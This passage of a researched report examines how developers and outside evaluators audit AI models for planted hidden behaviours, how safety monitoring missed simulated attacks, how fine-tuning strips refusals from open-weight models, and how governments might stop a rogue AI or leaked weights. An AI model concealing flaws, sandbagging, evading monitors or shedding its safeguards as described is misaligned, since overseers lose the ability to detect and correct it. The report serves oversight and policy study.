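The three best tools took the model out of its usual role as an assistant. The researchers had trained it not to confess in that role, but it could still give itself away when it wrote as the user or continued a plain text. These tools don't require the weights, but they do require more control over the input than an ordinary chat app offers, so an outside auditor would need permission from the company running the model.

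The agent's skill in using the tools mattered more than its access to them. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, its success rate was 34.5% to 35%, no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the audits where it could have asked the model to continue plain text, the agent never did so. The researchers expect more capable agents to need less help, and agents much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 were available by the end of 2026.

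The five tools that used the network's internals had mixed results. They did best on copies that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had been through the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On copies with the stronger kind of training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. One reason is that the tools produce a lot of noise. For example, a model pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

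In some cases, examining the model's internals helped a lot. One copy of the model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a second model trained to describe the network's activity in words. But two of the tools that only changed the input reached 15. For another behaviour, giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, none of the tools for examining internals helped. The agent found it in 15 of 16 attempts by having the model write the user's messages, because many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

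The hardest copies to audit had been trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. If real flaws resemble these, neither kind of tool would help an auditor much.

The overall rates probably overstate how well every method works. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a company given ten suspicions about a model, nine of them wrong, would have a lot to check. All 56 copies had something to find, so the figures don't measure false alarms, which were a major problem in the British experiment. Brief training on a single behaviour also leaves traces inside a network that are easier to read than those of a flaw that emerges gradually over a long training run. Searching the training data helped the teams in the 2025 audit, but none of the tools in AuditBench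 let the agent do this, so it doesn't test the value of a developer's training record.

### What the maker of a model would know

The people who had trained the models did not join the search in any of these experiments, because they knew what they had planted. The results therefore concern access to a model, not the experience of having built it.

The British experiment gives a hint of how useful that experience is. Its rules barred the auditors from seeing the training data or working out which public model each of the five came from. One of the honest models was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. It presumably looked like a larger model with oddly poor scores, and the auditors put the chance that it was underperforming on purpose at 95%, even though they had the original small model for comparison. Anyone who knew how the copy had been made would have known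 immediately that it was honest.

Developers also keep earlier versions of their models, so they always have the version from before fine-tuning, which outsiders often lack. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a study by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a network's activity before and after fine-tuning. This agent identified what the fine-tuning was about far more accurately than an agent that only asked questions.

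In both cases, though, the useful knowledge is a record or a file that a developer can give to someone else. Familiarity, such as remembering which bug appeared in which week or which test result looked odd, is harder to share. It may have helped Anthropic when it looked for the causes of its 2026 incidents, but no published experiment measures how much such familiarity helps. A developer also knows what it intended to build, but its plans won't show unintended flaws.

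### METR inside Anthropic

In 2026, several developers began sharing their access with outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had quite different amounts of access during the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June with API access and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because the tasks weren't difficult enough. The results were consistent with a model roughly in line with the existing trend, as was the information from Anthropic. A developer has the same problem if its own tests are too easy, but it can also watch what its engineers get done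 with the model every day.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Its stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

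That last power mattered in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence that were missing. So METR saw much of what Anthropic sees, but the public still can't check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

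Much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, and METR writes that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic's researchers evidently remained unsure even though the company had built the models.

The access also gave METR an informed basis for disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", so its readers couldn't have known how close the factor was to 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private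 version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, yet also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Outsiders also need access at the right time. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't affect the argument about timing.

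OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length, and two of the four organisations published their own terms. The table combines these accounts.

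| Assessor | What it examines | Time and staff | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Not given | The first phase covers only that run |
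| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Not given | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Its staff can read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and a large number of records from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff in advance and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report. In return, Transluce may publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.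 Transluce accepts no payment for the work and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Two days after the announcement, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He adds that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. METR's assignment, however, goes beyond checking OpenAI's own results. Within the chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and looks for problems the company may have overlooked.

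The auditors' right to explain what is missing makes these limits more acceptable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. If OpenAI withholds a document, readers can at least learn that a conclusion rests on incomplete evidence, though not what the document would have shown.

### An advantage the developer can share

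If a developer's edge in finding flaws comes from access, there is no technical reason an outsider couldn't have it too. METR's staff could learn as much from the weights, logs and training data as Anthropic's could. Employees can also tell outsiders some of what they remember, although Apollo Research's terms show that a company can control what happens to that information afterwards.

The developer still decides who gets access, for how long and what they may publish. This power is largely separate from skill at finding flaws. A company could use it to grant access freely while the findings are reassuring and restrict access when they are not, giving outsiders a biased sample of its models. None of the agreements described here is known to have been used this way, but they are only weeks old.

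Access alone isn't enough either. In the British experiment, auditors with the weights did worse than chance, and in AuditBench an agent with good tools often failed to use them. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that testing a model without the software around it can miss what the two can do together. An outside team that has examined models from several companies may have more of that expertise than a developer that knows only its own.

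Governments, rather than developers, could decide what access auditors get. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to resident examiners in banks, although bank examiners don't need an invitation from the bank. The company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

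## Whether a developer can stop a model once its weights are out

Finding a flaw only helps if someone can act on it. A developer that runs its own model can switch it off, as OpenAI did with some of its models in July 2026. It can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so any limits on that copy have to be in the weights themselves.

### On the developer's own servers

A hosted model runs on computers that the company owns or rents, so an employee with the right permissions could switch it off without understanding it or knowing how it was trained.

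Stopping an AI system takes some organisation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful systems have no single off button because they run across many computers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI changed its emergency procedures. An AI monitor reads the agents' chains of thought and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants the most serious cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

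Noticing a problem is harder than stopping it. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 in all ten. Even with a perfect off switch, a company would have had no reason to use it when its monitoring missed an attack.

Companies other than the developer can also stop a hosted agent. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells a product that lets businesses halt a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, everything on their account. The product also blocks the credentials the agent needs. A business can use it on an agent whose underlying model somebody else built.

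Suppose Bob has downloaded Alice's model. His copy runs without contacting her servers, so she can't switch it off. Alice may have published filters with the weights to block dangerous questions and answers, but Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially disable them. The only safeguards left are then the ones Alice trained into the weights, and Bob can change those weights with further training.

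Publishing weights can even make it harder to protect models that stay on the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

### How long refusals last

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers often measure how durable this training is by counting how many steps of further training (adjustments to the weights) it withstands.

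In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, an early attempt to make safeguards last. They trained a model against simulated attacks so that its safeguards would survive real ones. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined how durable such defences were. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that this study and a later one found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

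Later defences have also often proved weaker than first claimed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas independent testers found that the best resisted several hundred. As with fingerprints, a method's inventors tend to get better results than people trying to break it.

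Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test all models in the same way. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, searching through 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. They scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal.

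All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the worst attack, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering or similar attacks. The November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise concludes that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes users can make.

Safeguards can also fail by accident, since fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens its refusals. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the desire to remove safeguards on purpose. But once one skilled person publishes an altered model, others can use it without that skill.

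### Leaving the knowledge out

A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses still contains the answers. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned them. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They tried to keep the models from learning some fairly harmless biology, which stood in for knowledge of biological weapons.

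The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. That was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a less strict version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final phase and restored those that looked harmless, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

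Ignorance was hard to measure because always picking the longest of the four answers on the standard multiple-choice test gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores on unrelated subjects showed no apparent overall decline.

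The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology, using 305 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. The attack ended at 10,000 steps, so the experiment did not establish how much training would overcome the filtered models' resistance.

The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after further training on Wikipedia articles. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a network's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Bob may fine-tune his copy for an innocent reason, and doing so could undo a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

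Running 10,000 steps costs little. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost around $100 at a rental price of $3 per processor per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they think getting the right text is harder. The relatively harmless dataset they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise. The difficulty of making a dangerous dataset would protect considerably less if somebody published one, because later attackers could reuse it.

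Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models could answer them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. So a model connected to a search engine may be able to look up what it never learned, although its user could presumably run the same search.

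Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection against the attacks. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

This weakness could be useful to a developer that controls the servers its model runs on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights and give trusted customers access to it through a separate database.

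Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering may do little to stop a model from deceiving people or resisting shutdown, since those are also behaviours.

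The researchers also tried to teach the models falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then added the results to the training data. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing.

### Newer results on filtering

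The models in that study were small and weak even for their size, so it matters whether filtering still works as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that it works better on larger models. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They kept more of the useful text by hiding individual medical words and passages instead of deleting whole documents.

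This filtering made the largest model about 7,000 times less efficient at learning medicine, meaning that a model trained on unfiltered text could predict medical articles equally well with 1/7,000 of the computing. Deleting whole documents made learning only about 30 times less efficient. The filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It also resisted later fine-tuning ten times better than a model treated with a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

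In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go further by using some of the deleted documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They periodically interrupt ordinary training to adjust the weights this way, once every 50 steps in the main experiments.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needs to make each model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model does.

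| Model size (weights) | Whole documents removed | Medical words removed | Knowledge erased after training | Knowledge suppressed during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training multiplied the attacker's work by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, compared with removing documents alone. It also made the largest model slightly worse at general text and somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

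Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on roughly 20 billion tokens, so by this measure an attacker could still undo the suppression with only about a ten-thousandth as much text. When they continued the attack to about eight times that amount, the suppressed model was no better protected on medical questions than the one trained without medical words.

Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but lasted for 300 million in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues. The two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, which can improve when the model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions about specific facts. Their models were also larger, and the subject was different. Glarou and Jaggi's results therefore don't show that filtering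 lasts only 1/3,000 as long as people thought, and they don't justify multiplying the old figure by 20.

Only someone who trains a model from scratch can use these methods, so they give the developer an edge over outsiders. But Alice has to use them before she publishes the weights. Afterwards, she and Bob can alter a copy in the same ways, and her changes to her copy don't affect his.

### How dangerous OpenAI could make its own open model

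If Alice can't prevent tampering, she can at least find out before release how bad the result might be. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

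Further training reduced refusals to nearly zero without lowering the model's general abilities. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the published model scored 0 because it always refused. The altered model beat the human expert benchmark of about 20%, but it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

In cybersecurity, the changes made little difference. The published model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Neither version could break into a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be feasible when searching public code for flaws, but so many failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

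Overall, the altered model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, although the two scored about the same on a set of outside biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also found that other open models already did about as well on most of the biology tests, and it published the original model's weights.

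OpenAI had an interest in a result that allowed the release, but some of its choices made gpt-oss look more dangerous. For instance, it compared its altered model with rival open models that it had not altered. A bigger limitation is that the comparison dates from August 2025, and both open and closed models have advanced a great deal since. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against judging each release only by the danger it adds, because a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually reach a level that no company would have accepted in a single step.

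The study's evidence on data filtering is less encouraging. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved what it used from several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. Halving a dataset leaves a model plenty to learn from, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues had more success with much stricter filters.

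OpenAI's inside knowledge was valuable here because the company could attack the model with training methods that few outsiders have. But that knowledge could only help OpenAI decide whether to publish the model.

### Altered models on hosting sites

People remove safeguards from open-weight models and share the results. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A November article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks*, puts the number of such models at over 6,500 in July 2026.

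Removing safeguards is common, but these counts don't measure how much harm it does. Many of the models may be small, outdated or near-duplicates of one another. Some have legitimate uses. The search company Perplexity, for example, published an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek's R1 so that it would answer questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

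A developer can ask a hosting site to remove an altered version of its model, but the site decides whether to do so. If the model's licence allows modification, the developer may have no legal grounds to insist. Removal mainly deters casual users, because anyone who has already downloaded the altered version can upload it again under another name. The site can also take a model down without the developer's help, although the developer's fingerprints of the model might help it recognise a disguised copy.

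### Stopping a model that has spread

So far, Bob has been a person who wants to use the model, but a more extreme possibility is an AI system that acts outside human control and has spread to computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examines what the United States could do about such a system. Vermeer considers only a system that poses an imminent threat to humanity or the survival of the US government, and only measures that the country could take alone and at short notice.

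The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground to produce electromagnetic pulses, which can destroy electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with strong enough pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, even if each one affected 100,000 square kilometres. The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them.

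Even then, the machines running the AI might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the electromagnetic pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Damage to the power grid might stop the AI, but it would also severely hamper the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this would be highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

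Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very difficult. A government could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic and translate web addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. The internet has so many alternative routes that this probably wouldn't work completely, and it would cut off services that society depends on.

Vermeer also considers sending other AI programs to hunt the rogue system or to compete with it for computing resources. Nobody knows whether these programs would work against a sophisticated opponent, and they could get out of control themselves. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that governments should therefore plan together in advance and concentrate on preventing such a situation.

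None of these three measures requires having built the rogue system. Nuclear weapons and control over internet infrastructure belong to governments and network operators. The developer's knowledge might help most with the hunting programs, since defenders could test them on the original weights, but anyone with a copy of those weights could do the same.

A developer could be more useful in identifying whose system it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. The developer's records and model fingerprints might help establish this if investigators could obtain the model or enough of its output.

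Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. These are more practical when people know where a copy is running, and they depend on whoever owns the building or has legal authority over it. He also doesn't cover controls built into hardware beforehand. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence could stop a stolen or downloaded model without its developer's involvement. But the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to put the mechanism in all the most advanced ones, and engineers would have to make it much harder to bypass than current versions are.

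### What shutdown laws could require

California's SB 1047 was an early attempt to require developers to be able to shut down their models. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a set amount of computing. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the model's training and all copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled, but not copies outside its control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

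That definition matched what developers can do. It allowed a company to publish weights without promising to recall them, but it also meant the shutdown duty would not have helped against a leaked or downloaded copy.

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Congressman Ted Lieu and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

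The Act would also let the government decide when to use the switch, which goes beyond SB 1047's requirement that developers have one. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. It could also intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. This would address the risk that a company hesitates to shut down a profitable product.

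An order to shut down a model works only if the company that receives it can obey. If Bob removes the safeguards from his copy of Alice's model and uses it to attack a power station, Alice has no way to shut that copy down. A law that required her to shut down every copy would in effect prohibit publishing the weights of the most powerful models. If the law covered only the copies she controls, it would not reach copies like Bob's, which is the same gap SB 1047 had.

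*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that Kennedy's separate proposal would join two other Senate bills, one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and one from Josh Hawley on AI safety. None of the three had a date for a vote.

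## Records of leaked weights and disputed origins

A developer that can't switch off an outside copy of its model may still want to know that the copy exists, prove where it came from and make whoever runs it stop. Six leaks and disputes between 2023 and 2026 give some idea of how well developers can do these things. Outsiders noticed first in all six, as far as is publicly known.

### Meta's LLaMA

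On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who accepted a noncommercial licence. Researchers had to request access, and Meta approved them case by case, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a link to download the whole package appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan a week after the release. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

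The link gave the model's name, so nobody needed a fingerprint to recognise it. An approved researcher could have confirmed this by comparing the leaked files with a legitimate copy. Identifying the researcher who leaked them would have been harder. Marks that differ between copies, like those Chen and colleagues designed three years later, are meant to trace a leak to the person who received that copy.

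The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who have downloaded a file pass pieces of it on to others, so Meta had no central server to complain about, but it could complain to websites where users posted further copies, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub received Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) 17 days after the leak. Meta alleged that all or most of the copies of the project it had complained about infringed its rights to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the project and its copies, 403 repositories in total.

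The notice didn't affect the torrents or the copies on people's own computers. It relied on a legal claim to the material and required no special knowledge of the model.

### The miqu leak

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that early testers found that it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral, on most tests. Users began to suspect that miqu was also Mistral's. VentureBeat reports that some thought the company had leaked it on purpose, since Mistral liked to release models without announcement, while others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

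Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended the speculation on 31 January, a few days after the upload. In a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024), he wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had made the model by training Llama 2 further.

There is no public evidence that the watermark helped identify the leaked model. Users guessed its origin without a key to detect the watermark, and Mistral didn't need one either, because it could compare the leaked file with the original weights. If each customer's copy carried a different mark, Mistral may have learned from it which customer was responsible, but Mensch didn't say so. He also didn't explain whether the mark was in the weights or in the text the model produced.

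Mensch's post contained no technical proof, but people had good reason to believe him because a company gains little by falsely admitting that it has lost control of a model. Only Mistral could confirm that the model was its own, but it did so after outsiders had already guessed.

It also didn't bring the model back. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked for miqu to be removed out of respect for Mistral. Mistral doesn't appear to have asked for this itself. Other users converted the compressed weights into a format that is easier to train and published fine-tuned versions. Mistral's best remedy was probably a claim against the customer, with whom it presumably had a contract.

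### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

On 29 May 2024, two computer science students at Stanford and a graduate of the University of Southern California announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images as well as text. China Daily reports that Chinese internet users then raised concerns about the project. Llama3-V closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. According to Yicai Global, the two models had the same structure and configuration file.

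According to a second-hand account of further tests on BestHub, MiniCPM's weights ran in Llama3-V's software once the testers had renamed the variables, and adding a little random noise to those weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. The testers used files that both teams had published, so ModelBest had no advantage over anyone else in running these tests.

Another piece of evidence depended on ModelBest's private knowledge. On 2 June, the company confirmed that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, Chinese texts written on bamboo strips during the Warring States period (475–221 BC). Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and ModelBest's chief scientist, said his team had scanned and annotated the slips word by word and had never published the data. Shine quotes him as saying that "even the error examples are the same".

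This is the clearest public case of private training data serving as proof. Unrelated models can behave alike because they learned from the same public text, but if Liu was right, nobody outside his team had this text. The students could have photographed and annotated some slips themselves, but then their model would be very unlikely to have made the same errors. They could also have trained their model on MiniCPM's answers, which might have passed on both the skill and the errors without anyone copying the weights. The matching files and the noise test make that much less likely.

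Only ModelBest could vouch that the data had never been public, and everyone else had to take its word for it. Anyone with pictures of the slips could make the comparison, because MiniCPM's weights were available to download. The slips worked much like a secret question and answer, except that the developers had added them to teach the model something. Someone who copied the model and looked for planted phrases would have had no particular reason to test it on ancient bamboo slips.

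Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that the two Stanford students apologised on X on 3 June, five days after the launch. They also withdrew Llama3-V. The South China Morning Post quotes them as conceding that "our architecture is very similar", which is a narrower admission than the accusation, because two models can have similar architectures and entirely different weights.

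ModelBest didn't have to go to court. Liu told a reporter that it would be a great virtue if the students acknowledged their mistakes and made amends, according to TechNode (2024), and the director of Stanford's AI laboratory publicly condemned the plagiarism. Such pressure works on students who have put their names to a project, but it would have achieved little against whoever uploaded miqu.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

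Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network process each token. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub that accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen 2.5, an open Alibaba model with 14 billion weights. The unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business site TMTPost.

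In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attention weights vary within each layer and compared the layer-by-layer pattern between models. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen 2.5 was 0.927, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. But some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, and the main comparison covered only twelve models, so the figure was good reason for suspicion but little more.

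The paper's more telling comparison was between a Qwen model and a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly made by enlarging it, a process called upcycling. The patterns in the two models remained similar, which showed that the method could recognise the kind of copying that the group alleged.

Huawei rejected the conclusion on 5 July. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei's research laboratory acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. According to The Decoder, Huawei insisted it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own hardware. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived.

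In August, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) reported a stronger test in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. They compared the lists of numbers that the two models use to represent the 101,486 tokens they have in common. When they looked for the best way to line up the two sets of lists, they found that Pangu's were close to a reordered version of Qwen's.

On Zhang and Goldstein's scale, a perfect match between Pangu and Qwen would score 5,120, and Pangu scored 3,862. By their formula, unrelated models would almost never score above roughly 280, even after the search had picked the most favourable ordering. They interpret the reordering as an attempt at disguise and conclude that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights.

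Their result is hard to explain if the two companies trained their models independently. But comparing weights can't show which model came first or whether anyone broke the rules. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which proposes a similar test, gives the same warning about its own method. Zhang and Goldstein inferred which model came first partly from the release dates, since Qwen 2.5 had come out about nine months before Pangu.

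All of this evidence came from published weights, so Alibaba had no special role. It could have gone further than outsiders by testing Pangu for traces of Qwen's training order, which only Alibaba knows. Even with a conclusive result, Alibaba could have demanded credit but would have had a weak case for making Huawei withdraw Pangu, because the licence of this Qwen model allows others to modify and reuse it as long as they keep the required notices.

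### A false alarm in South Korea

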